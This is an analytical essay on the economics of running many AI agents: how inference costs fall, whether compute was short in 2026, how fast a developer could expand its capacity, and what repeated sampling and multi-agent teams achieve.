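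Repeated attempts can quickly become expensive as tasks get longer. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of work and completes half of all one-hour tasks, it will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and only one in 32 five-hour tasks. On average, a company would pay for 32 attempts to get one five-hour task done, compared with two for a one-hour task, so each hour of finished work would cost 16 times as much. The company would also need a way to recognise the successful attempt. A tenfold price cut would extend the affordable task length by only about three hours, because each extra hour doubles the number of attempts needed. A model that fails less often would help much more.

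A rough forecast from around the time of o3 illustrates how inference scaling could limit the number of copies. Its author supposed that the first AI to match top human experts would cost ten times as much as they do, or $3,000 for work that an expert does in an hour for $300. OpenAI was then spending about $5 billion a year on compute. If spending tripled every year, a leading developer would have about $15 million of compute per hour after three years, enough to do the work of 5,000 experts at a time. Since chips can work about four times as many hours a week as people, this is equivalent to employing 20,000 experts. Karnofsky's figure is more than 10,000 times as high.

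The developer might not even run those 20,000. If a weaker setting costs a hundredth as much, the developer might accomplish more by using the same compute for many easier tasks. The author also thought the costly phase could last as little as three months, because efficiency had been improving quickly.

### How fast does a fixed capability get cheaper?

Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of reaching a given benchmark score between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. Their main estimates include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

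On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5). On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (interval 5.3 to 25.9). The central estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but with so few data points, the cost may not have fallen at all. The cost of high scores fell fastest. On GPQA Diamond, the annual factor was 31 in the highest range of scores and 1.7 in the lowest.

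More recent data from Epoch AI suggest that costs fall faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored the same for 0.04 cents a question.

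The price of a capability falls more slowly as the capability gets older. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance fell 66% a quarter when that level was new and 32% a quarter two years later. One explanation they suggest is that companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competitors catch up. In that case, part of the early fall is a cut in profit margins, which lets customers pay for more instances but doesn't increase the number that the same chips can run.

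Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline across the whole market. Zhu combined more than 21,000 list prices with a capability scale drawn from 64 benchmarks to estimate how the price per token changed at a constant level of capability. The price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the decline occurred in two months, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The price did not fall from January to July 2026.

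A company that wants many copies will choose the cheapest model that can do the job, so that model's price is more relevant than the market average. Zhu found that the lowest price per token among the more capable models still fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the capability threshold. Averaging therefore does not fully explain the difference from the other estimates.

Prices per token also don't reflect changes in the number of tokens a task takes. An earlier version of Zhu's paper included a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew it because the data did not establish a decline. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI had identified as the cheapest way to reach a given score, so Zhu could not test the 13-fold estimate.

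### How long do high inference costs last?

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference costs will be a lasting burden. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference at every use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to two of his claims.

Ord claims that reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs. The developer must therefore pay for more inference to benefit from the training. He also claims that reinforcement learning itself improves performance little for the compute it uses. He based this on a chart of mathematics exam scores that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Increasing inference compute 100-fold raised the score from around 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from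 about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take two successive 100-fold increases in reinforcement learning compute, or 10,000 times as much.

Epoch AI considered the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure limited. The chart had only a few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axis. Better algorithms can also change how much performance improves with more compute. In one comparison, scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute under a newer method as under an older one.

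Epoch AI agreed that inference can be costly at first, but doubted that it would stay that way. Its example was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score. Each token cost about three times as much, but the total cost still fell by a factor of three in eight months, or a factor of about five per year. Someone looking only at the price per token would wrongly conclude that this result had become more expensive.

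Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a fixed capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a task that initially costs $50,000 would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. The decline could slow down, because models below some size may be too weak for general work as agents, however well developers train them. Small models that learn by imitating larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the real decline may be slower than the measured one.

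Epoch AI's figures only partly address Ord's concern, because they cover older capabilities and he was concerned with the newest ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best model available on each benchmark became 3 to 18 times as expensive every year, even while reaching any given score became cheaper. If each new capability needs more inference than the last, the newest capabilities can remain expensive indefinitely.

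It is less clear that frontier capabilities are becoming more expensive relative to human labour. Ord found that the cost of running models on METR's tasks rose steeply as the models approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost as much as $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, which is more than a person would charge.

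Redwood Research reached the opposite conclusion. It compared what successive frontier models and people cost on tasks of the length that each model completes half the time, and found that the models' relative cost had not risen. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months. This result is more relevant than Ord's to a developer that can wait, because if affordable task lengths double every three months, paying the steep prices Ord describes at the limit of a model's ability mostly buys a result a few months early.

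### From scarce to abundant

This table shows how quickly scarcity might end. It starts from the 20,000 expert-level AIs in the forecast above and gives the number a developer could run under different annual changes, if the capability stays the same.

| Annual change | At first | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chips, algorithms 3 times as efficient | 20,000 | 60,000 | 180,000 |
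| Same budget, price falls 5-fold | 20,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Same budget, price falls 10-fold | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Budget triples, price falls 10-fold | 20,000 | 600,000 | 18 million |

The threefold gain in the first row is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of progress in algorithms. They used open models because anyone can run them, so competition should keep prices close to cost. The cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond with these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. Hardware of a given performance becomes about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2 for better algorithms. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a similar rate for hardware, with performance per dollar doubling about every two years, or rising by a factor of 1.41 a year.

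The 5- and 10-fold price falls in the other rows already include the effect of better hardware. A forecaster who starts from a budget in dollars should therefore multiply the budget's growth by the fall in price, without adding a separate factor for hardware. One who starts from H100e should multiply its growth only by the gain from algorithms, because better chips already count as more H100e.

Suppose a developer's budget doubles and the price falls fivefold, with no change in profit margins. The developer can then run ten times as many instances. Measured in H100e, its compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.43 = 2.86, and its algorithms become 5 ÷ 1.43 = 3.5 times as efficient. Multiplying these two factors also gives ten. Multiplying 2.86 by 5 would give 14, which is too high because it counts the better chips twice.

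Once expert-level AI is abundant, inference scaling could also make more capable AI available in small numbers. With the 2 million instances in the third row, a developer could keep 1 million at expert level and use the rest of its compute to run 10,000 with 100 times as much each. If results keep improving with more inference, those 10,000 could be well beyond any human expert. The developer might use the expert-level instances for software fixes and routine experiments, and save the 10,000 for problems that no number of ordinary experts could solve. If the extra inference brought little improvement, the developer would do better to run all 2 million at expert level.

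## Is compute short today, and how fast could that change?

Compute was short for most of 2026, but the market began to loosen in November. Renting one of Nvidia's newest chips still cost much more than it had a year earlier, but some companies were trying to hand off rented chips they no longer needed. Amazon was keeping new racks in warehouses because some of its data centres lacked the power to run them.

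A single developer could probably increase its compute by up to a third within months by renting another company's data centre. If it also stopped training new models, it could more than double the number of instances it runs. A tenfold increase in compute would take over a year and a half, even if the developer's compute grew as fast as OpenAI's has.

### Supply and demand

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. The total arithmetic speed of AI chips is rising at this rate, and their total memory bandwidth is rising slightly faster, at 4.1-fold a year.

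Demand is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many tokens customers would buy if prices and models stayed the same. Epoch AI instead used the number of tokens that Google processes and an estimate of the total for all providers by the research newsletter Exponential View. Both had grown about tenfold in a year. If supply and demand kept growing at these rates, demand would almost triple relative to supply every year.

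There was still spare computing capacity in May. Exponential View's total was about 5 billion tokens a second, including input tokens. Epoch AI calculated that the Blackwell racks alone could process all of them with a model the size of Kimi K2.6, if requests were short or medium-length.

Coding agents would reach the limit first because of their long histories. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple do, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the racks could produce only about 500 million a second.

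The tenfold figure is weaker evidence than the 3.4-fold one. It counts tokens from small, cheap models the same as tokens from large ones, so demand for chips may have grown much less than demand for tokens. Providers also cut many of their prices over the period, which encouraged people to use more.

Companies' behaviour is better evidence of a shortage. Anthropic reduced its customers' usage quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to work at other times. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that startups that rent chips and resell their output were finding it harder to get enough capacity. Kulp's *What happens if your neocloud fails?* quotes an executive at an IT services firm who warned companies not to assume they could replace a failed supplier, since capacity was "very difficult" to find.

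Suppliers further up the chain also have little to spare. According to Fakti.bg's *Шефът на OpenAI охлади свръхочакванията на производителите на чипове*, the memory maker Micron had already signed contracts for more than 75% of its fiscal 2027 shipments, and Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, had sold nearly all its capacity for that year. In the same article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that several chipmakers were planning to sell to the same few AI companies, so their combined plans might exceed what those companies could use. But he still thought supply was lagging behind demand in the short term.

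Electricity is another limit. Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that US data centres will be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws up to 142 kilowatts, so 32 gigawatts could run about 225,000 racks, not counting cooling. That is nearly five times the number of Blackwell racks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

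### What chips cost to rent

Between January and October 2026, rental prices rose 160% for Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, 120% for the newer B200, and 35% for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January.

These figures come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which used data from Ornn, a company that tracks chip rents. a16z invests in AI companies, so it benefits if others believe chips hold their value. A Russian article about the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), puts the increases at 143% for the H200 and 54% for the H100. The article may have mixed up two measures, since Asianet Newsable gives 143% as the most by which any chip's rent exceeded the level expected from normal ageing.

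Rents for some Nvidia chips fell in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply", meaning a surplus of chips on the market. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays the details. An executive at an inference company said that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's best chips had fallen by 30% to 40% within weeks. Eugene Cheah, the chief executive of Featherless AI, had just agreed to leases of three to five years at up to 20% below October's average.

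Both men rent chips, so they gain if suppliers believe prices are falling. Ornn's data showed a smaller drop of 8.8% in the hourly rent of a B200 between 8 and 24 November. Rents had also fallen before and recovered. In the first quarter, H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January levels.

Part of November's fall came from a change in US policy rather than weaker demand for AI. On 16 November, the US government announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that this left thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips in need of new customers. Chinese developers presumably still wanted the chips but could no longer count on renting them.

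The hourly rent of a B300 fell by 7% in about a month, to $7.19, but was still 58% higher than the $4.55 of a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The figures come from an index owned by Liquid Compute, a startup that is building an exchange for trading compute and therefore benefits from attention to price swings.

No single market price shows whether compute is short. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) give other price readings. The last row of the table below comes from a SemiAnalysis note about SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) describes the note.

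| Measure | Chip | Date in 2026 | Dollars per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual transactions | H100 | Mid-October | 2.74 |
| Advertised rates | H100 | Mid-October | 3.53 |
| Liquid Compute's index | B300 | 24 November | 7.19 |
| Implied rental price | B300 | 28 November | 10.85 |
| SpaceX's offers for small clusters | B200 and B300 | Late November | 10 to 12 |

SpaceX had been asking $15 to $15.50 before it cut its price. Analysts at New Street Research thought this large cut only brought the price for small customers closer to what large ones already paid. When S&P Global Energy launched its own daily chip prices, it noted that rental prices depend on the chip, the provider, the type of service and the contract. A trend within one index is therefore more informative than a comparison between two.

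### Who uses the world's chips

The companies best known for AI neither own nor use most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take three months to go into service after their sale, or about 12 million if they take six.

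OpenAI had around 1.7 million of these, Anthropic probably a little over 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's total, but they also needed chips for other work, such as choosing which posts and ads to show people, and Google rented out many more to cloud customers. Epoch AI's rough guess is that frontier AI work used about half of each company's chips. If so, all five developers together would have used less than half of the world's AI compute.

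The rest ran smaller developers' models, open models, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and research in fields such as biology and robotics. A frontier developer could get some of these chips by outbidding their current users, but the world's total compute would not increase. Epoch AI's estimate therefore indicates how far one developer could expand by taking chips from other users, and is not evidence of a surplus.

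### Warehoused and resold chips

There are many reports of unused chips, but many of them come from the same few sources. The best documented case is Amazon's. Infobae, IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* and Singh (2026), in *Explained*, all rely on an October article by Business Insider, which had seen internal Amazon emails from August.

According to the emails, Amazon expected to receive $5 billion worth of GB300 racks that month and about $3 billion each month after that. It was taking delivery before the data centres were ready, and some racks went to warehouses because the sites lacked power. At least one team had no clear plan for moving its racks into a data centre.

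Amazon replied that storing finished hardware near its destination was good practice, and denied that it lacked an overall plan. IBTimes UK points out that the emails do not prove that all the racks were idle. Even if all $5 billion worth had been idle, that would be about 2% of the $220 billion Amazon planned to invest in 2026.

Ed Zitron, an analyst and critic of the AI boom, gives a much larger figure. He estimates that $200 billion to $300 billion worth of chips across the industry might be in storage or without power, Infobae reports. Nvidia's revenue over its two latest quarters was about $204 billion. At that rate, if chips take three to six months to go into service, as Epoch AI assumes, $100 billion to $200 billion worth would be waiting to go into service at any time. The lower end of Zitron's range could therefore reflect ordinary delays in shipping and installation.

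The most dramatic claim comes from *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion piece on the technology site TechRadar. Its headline figure refers to chips that ordinary businesses own, so it does not apply to cloud companies or AI developers.

The Information's December story on resales, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, relied on brokers, who arrange deals between companies with spare chips and companies that want them. A Chinese-language summary, 世界新聞網's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, adds that one seller was a well-known startup with tens of millions of dollars in monthly revenue. The brokers are in a good position to see such deals, but they see only the companies that come to them, and they have a reason to talk up the supply of bargains because they earn money from the deals.

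According to a TechCrunch article cited in the same summary, three rental price indices stayed fairly stable. Prices would probably have fallen if demand had collapsed, but the indices mostly cover neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. They barely cover the largest cloud companies, which account for most of the demand.

TechCrunch also reported that total spending on AI had stopped growing, citing data from the model marketplace OpenRouter and the payments company Ramp. In October, a16z had cited rising token use on OpenRouter as a sign of strong demand. Spending can stay flat while token use rises if the price per token falls. Flat spending would still be a problem for anyone who bought chips expecting revenue to keep rising.

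### How shortage and surplus can exist together

An hour on one chip is not always a substitute for an hour on another. Suppose a startup needs 1,000 Blackwell chips in the United States for the next three months. A broker might know of 1,000 in Malaysia, another 1,000 in a warehouse without power, and a third lot available only on a three-year lease. The startup would face a shortage even though all three owners had surplus chips.

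Contracts cause much of the mismatch. Developers sign leases for several years to be sure of getting chips, but their needs rise and fall with each training run, so a company can go from having too many chips to too few within a few months. One broker told The Information that he had expected developers to start renting out their clusters between runs.

Usable compute also depends on software and the mix of chips. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis had around 300,000 H100e, yet SpaceX struggled to use it well. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, attributes this to communication delays and mismatched chips when SpaceX tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Such problems are serious for a training run that spans several sites, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. They matter much less for inference, because a single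 rack can serve its own requests without waiting for others.

Some surplus chips could be in use within days if a suitable customer appeared, while others can't be used until a power line is finished. A count of idle chips that combines the two is therefore a poor guide to how quickly compute could grow.

### Ways to get more compute quickly

The next table shows how much one developer could gain by each route. The increases are rough and come from different companies, so they indicate only the scale of each gain.

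| Route | Possible increase | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Move all chips from training to inference | 2.3-fold for inference, at OpenAI's 2025 split | Short, since the chips are already running |
| Rent a rival's data centre | Up to 1.3-fold (Anthropic and Colossus 1) | Negotiation and setup |
| Improve serving software | At most 1.5-fold to 3.3-fold from higher utilisation | Depends on the engineering work |
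| Rents fall by 35% | 1.5-fold on the same budget | As contracts come up for renewal |
| Buy tens of thousands of chips | Depends on budget and supply | About six months |
| Build a data centre | More than 2-fold (xAI's plan for Colossus 2) | Usually one to two years |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year from 2023 to 2025, or doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows 30% in a little over two months, so a 30% increase is a jump only if it arrives faster than that or comes on top of normal growth.

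A developer could run more instances of a model by moving chips from training to inference. OpenAI used 44% of its compute for inference, according to Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. Using all of it for inference would multiply the number of instances by 1 ÷ 0.44, or about 2.3. This is probably the fastest way to add instances, because the chips already have power, cooling and an operator. But the developer would have to stop training its next model and running experiments, so it is unlikely to keep all its chips on inference for long unless it has paused training for another reason. Some training clusters would also need new software or more memory to serve a model efficiently.

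In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of the larger Colossus 2 from a rival, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 added at most 30% to the million or more H100e that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. If the whole payment were for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.70 per H100e per hour, about twice the H100 transaction price in October. Epoch AI thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium.

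The arrangement has since grown, and CafeF reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX will reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. NOWnews says that SpaceX's customers can cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period, so a company's supply of compute could also shrink quickly. SemiAnalysis expects that Anthropic may give up about 50,000 H200s in 2027. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, disputes that Anthropic is leaving and says it wants another 10 gigawatts.

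In Epoch AI's calibration, serving software reaches 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak bandwidth. Perfect software could therefore raise output by a factor of 1.5 when arithmetic is the limit (1 ÷ 0.65), or 3.3 when bandwidth is (1 ÷ 0.30). Real gains would be smaller. Methods that reduce the work itself can go further, and one of them, speculative decoding, raises output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 overall. Most large providers probably use it already, so the next gain of that size would have to come from a new idea.

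If a fall in demand cut rents by 35%, a developer could rent about 1.5 times as many chips for the same money. Renting ten times as many would require a 90% fall. Financial trouble among neoclouds could cause part of that fall. Kulp cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that four in five neoclouds could fail or be bought by 2030. A Gartner analyst expected new owners to take over their chips and probably reprice them.

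Cheap chips would be most useful to a developer with a use for them that nobody else had. If demand fell because there was no more profitable work for existing models to do, the chips to run a much more capable successor would already be installed, as in a classic hardware overhang.

For larger increases, a developer needs new hardware. Epoch AI estimated in an earlier essay that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips and one to two years to build a data centre for hundreds of thousands. A very large power plant takes two to three years, and an advanced chip factory four to five. Determined companies can build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Building quickly is harder where workers are scarce. Infobae reports that Amazon expects to house construction workers on its sites in west Texas for the two to three years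 its projects will take.

A large new data centre can add a lot of compute. xAI planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100e, more than double all the compute the company had at the end of 2025. But large sites usually open one building at a time, and outsiders can tell they are coming long before they open.

Several of these routes can be combined because they change different terms in the formula for the number of instances. A developer that moved all its chips to inference, rented 30% more and raised its software efficiency by half would have 2.3 × 1.3 × 1.5 = 4.5 times as much inference capacity, though most of the increase depends on giving up training. This is about the largest increase plausible within a few months, and it equals roughly thirteen months of OpenAI's usual growth.

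### When the headroom runs out

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow their compute faster than the industry because they started with a small share of the total. Epoch AI puts their combined share at 15% to 20% of operating compute at the end of 2025. In its simple illustration, the two start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

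The larger a developer's share of the world's compute, the less it can gain by taking over everyone else's chips. A developer with 10% could in principle increase its compute tenfold this way, but one with 40% could increase it only 2.5-fold. Once a developer has all the existing chips, its compute can grow only as fast as the industry makes new ones and connects them to power.

Speeding up the whole industry would be extremely expensive. Epoch AI expected annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers hold most of the supply, that spending would have to more than double every year for them to keep quadrupling their compute, even as chips get cheaper. Epoch AI thought this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

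Its earlier essay predicted that longer lead times would slow growth even sooner, with each tenfold increase in scale adding about a year. OpenAI showed little sign of this slowdown by 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025.

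## What do more parallel agents achieve?

Extra agents help most when they work on unrelated tasks. Ten times as many agents can then do ten times as much work, as long as there are enough tasks worth doing. Many attempts at one task help only if someone can recognise a successful attempt, and each attempt adds less than the one before. Agents that divide a task can finish it sooner, but some steps have to wait for others, and on some tasks a team does worse than a single agent with the same compute.

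### Many unrelated tasks

When the company with 900 extra chips went from 500 agents to 5,000, its output could grow tenfold, because no agent needed information about what the others were doing.

The value of the work usually grows more slowly than the number of agents, because a sensible company does its most valuable tasks first. Suppose a company has a backlog of 50,000 small software fixes, each of which takes an agent an hour. If 5,000 are worth $100 each and the other 45,000 are worth $10 each, 500 agents can do $500,000 worth of work in ten hours. In the same time, 5,000 agents can do $950,000 worth, which is less than twice as much.

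Human review can also become the limit. If a person needs five minutes to check each fix, 500 agents keep about 40 reviewers busy and 5,000 agents keep more than 400 busy. A company without that many reviewers has to release unchecked fixes or let them pile up.

### Many attempts at one task

Repeated sampling means running a model many times on the same task in the hope that at least one attempt succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

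1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of success, 50 attempts give 92%, and 100 attempts give 99.4%. The first ten attempts add 40 percentage points, while going from 40 to 50 adds only five. A company with enough chips can run all the attempts at once, so 100 of them take no longer than the slowest one.

The formula is correct only if the attempts fail independently, but copies of the same model tend to get stuck on the same problems. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time on half of a company's tasks and never succeeds on the other half. Its average success rate is 5%, but 100 attempts at each task will solve only about half of the tasks, not 99.4%.

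*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on a set of mathematics problems. With 100 samples per problem, at least one answer was correct for 82.9% of the problems. With 10,000 samples, this rose to 98.44%. The formula implies that fewer than 240 samples per problem would have been enough to reach that level if every problem had been equally hard. The model needed so many more because some problems were much harder for it than others.

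Someone also has to pick out the correct answer. For software, tests can often do this. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that without such a check, repeated sampling needs a way to combine the answers, such as majority voting, which chooses the most common one. If the model's most common answer is wrong, more samples won't fix the mistake. Another option is a reward model, which scores each answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, both methods stopped improving after about 100 samples, though the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising.

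*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) states that choosing the highest-scoring answer works only when a correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. More samples provide more correct answers, but also more wrong ones that might score highly by accident.

A checker can be quite accurate and still accept mostly wrong answers when correct ones are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts all of them along with 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 10 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only about a one in six chance of being correct. Running 100,000 attempts doesn't change those odds. With a perfect checker, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly be enough to find a correct answer.

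### One task divided among agents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature that answers research questions. A lead agent plans the search and gives parts of the question to subagents, which search at the same time and report back. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found them by splitting up the search, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

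Some of the gain probably came from using more compute. Anthropic's single agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

Early versions of the system also wasted effort. The lead agent sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. When it gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis and two others duplicated each other's research on current supply chains. More detailed instructions reduced this duplication. Anthropic still thought that most coding was a poor fit for teams of agents, because it had fewer parts that they could work on separately.

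Two software projects in 2026 nevertheless used teams of agents on a large scale. They relied on tests and shared files to divide the work, so the agents had little need to talk to one another.

| | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 16 | About 64 at peak |
| Duration | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Output tokens | 140 million | 690 million |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
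| Lines of code | 100,000 | About 1 million |
| Main check | Compiler test suites | Bun's existing test suite |

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes the first project. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, worked on its own copy of the code and then merged its changes. While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could choose a different one to work on.

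This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 of them didn't help. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with an established compiler called GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the agents' compiler had mishandled at least one of the files it was given. The agents could then look for different bugs in different files.

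The finished compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. However, the code it produces is less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off, and it relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

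*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the larger project. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, now works at Anthropic. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. The work ran in about 50 workflows, each a loop that handled one stage. Typically, one agent wrote code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth corrected them.

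The old program was already divided into 1,448 files, which the agents could translate separately. When the complete draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the workflow grouped them by file and distributed them among 64 agents. Agents working in the same folder still undid each other's changes until Sumner banned the commands responsible. The machine they shared also ran out of disk space several times.

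The new version passed the whole test suite on all six types of system that Bun is tested on. It introduced 19 known bugs, which Sumner's team has since fixed. Sumner thinks the work would have taken three engineers about a year. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic already uses the new version there.

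Neither project had a single agent attempt the same job, so they do not show how much time the extra agents saved. Both projects used little hardware. The Bun port averaged about 730 output tokens a second, while one Blackwell rack running a model the size of Kimi K2.6 could produce about 28,000 a second, by the earlier rough estimate for agents with long histories. Existing chips could therefore run far larger teams if the work could be divided among that many agents.

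How agents coordinate can matter as much as their number. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) summarises trials by Cursor, which makes a code editor. The agents in Cursor's first teams had equal roles and locked shared files while working on them. The locks became a bottleneck, and the agents avoided risky changes. Cursor had more success with separate roles, in which planners create tasks, workers carry them out without consulting one another, and judges decide when a round of work is finished.

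### Teams and single agents with equal compute

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compares single agents with teams given the same tools, prompts and total compute, to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra compute. It tests up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. In one of the four team designs, agents work alone and a final step combines their results. The other three use a lead agent, a discussion among equals, or both.

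| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent's average score | Change with a team, by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench | Common office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 52% | −15% to −2% |
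| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. On Finance Agent, for instance, teams with a lead agent scored 63%, while a single agent scored 35%. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third looks at operations.

Every team design did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall in three steps, looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and then crafting. A team with a lead agent had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, though looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only a third agent did necessary work, and the agents' messages to each other used up tokens they needed for planning.

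Teams also tended not to help when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This was the paper's most statistically robust pattern, though it had exceptions, such as the small gain on Workbench. Teams also needed many more turns to coordinate. A single agent took about 7 per task, while a team with a lead agent took 28. In the paper's fitted formula, doubling the number of agents roughly triples the total number of turns.

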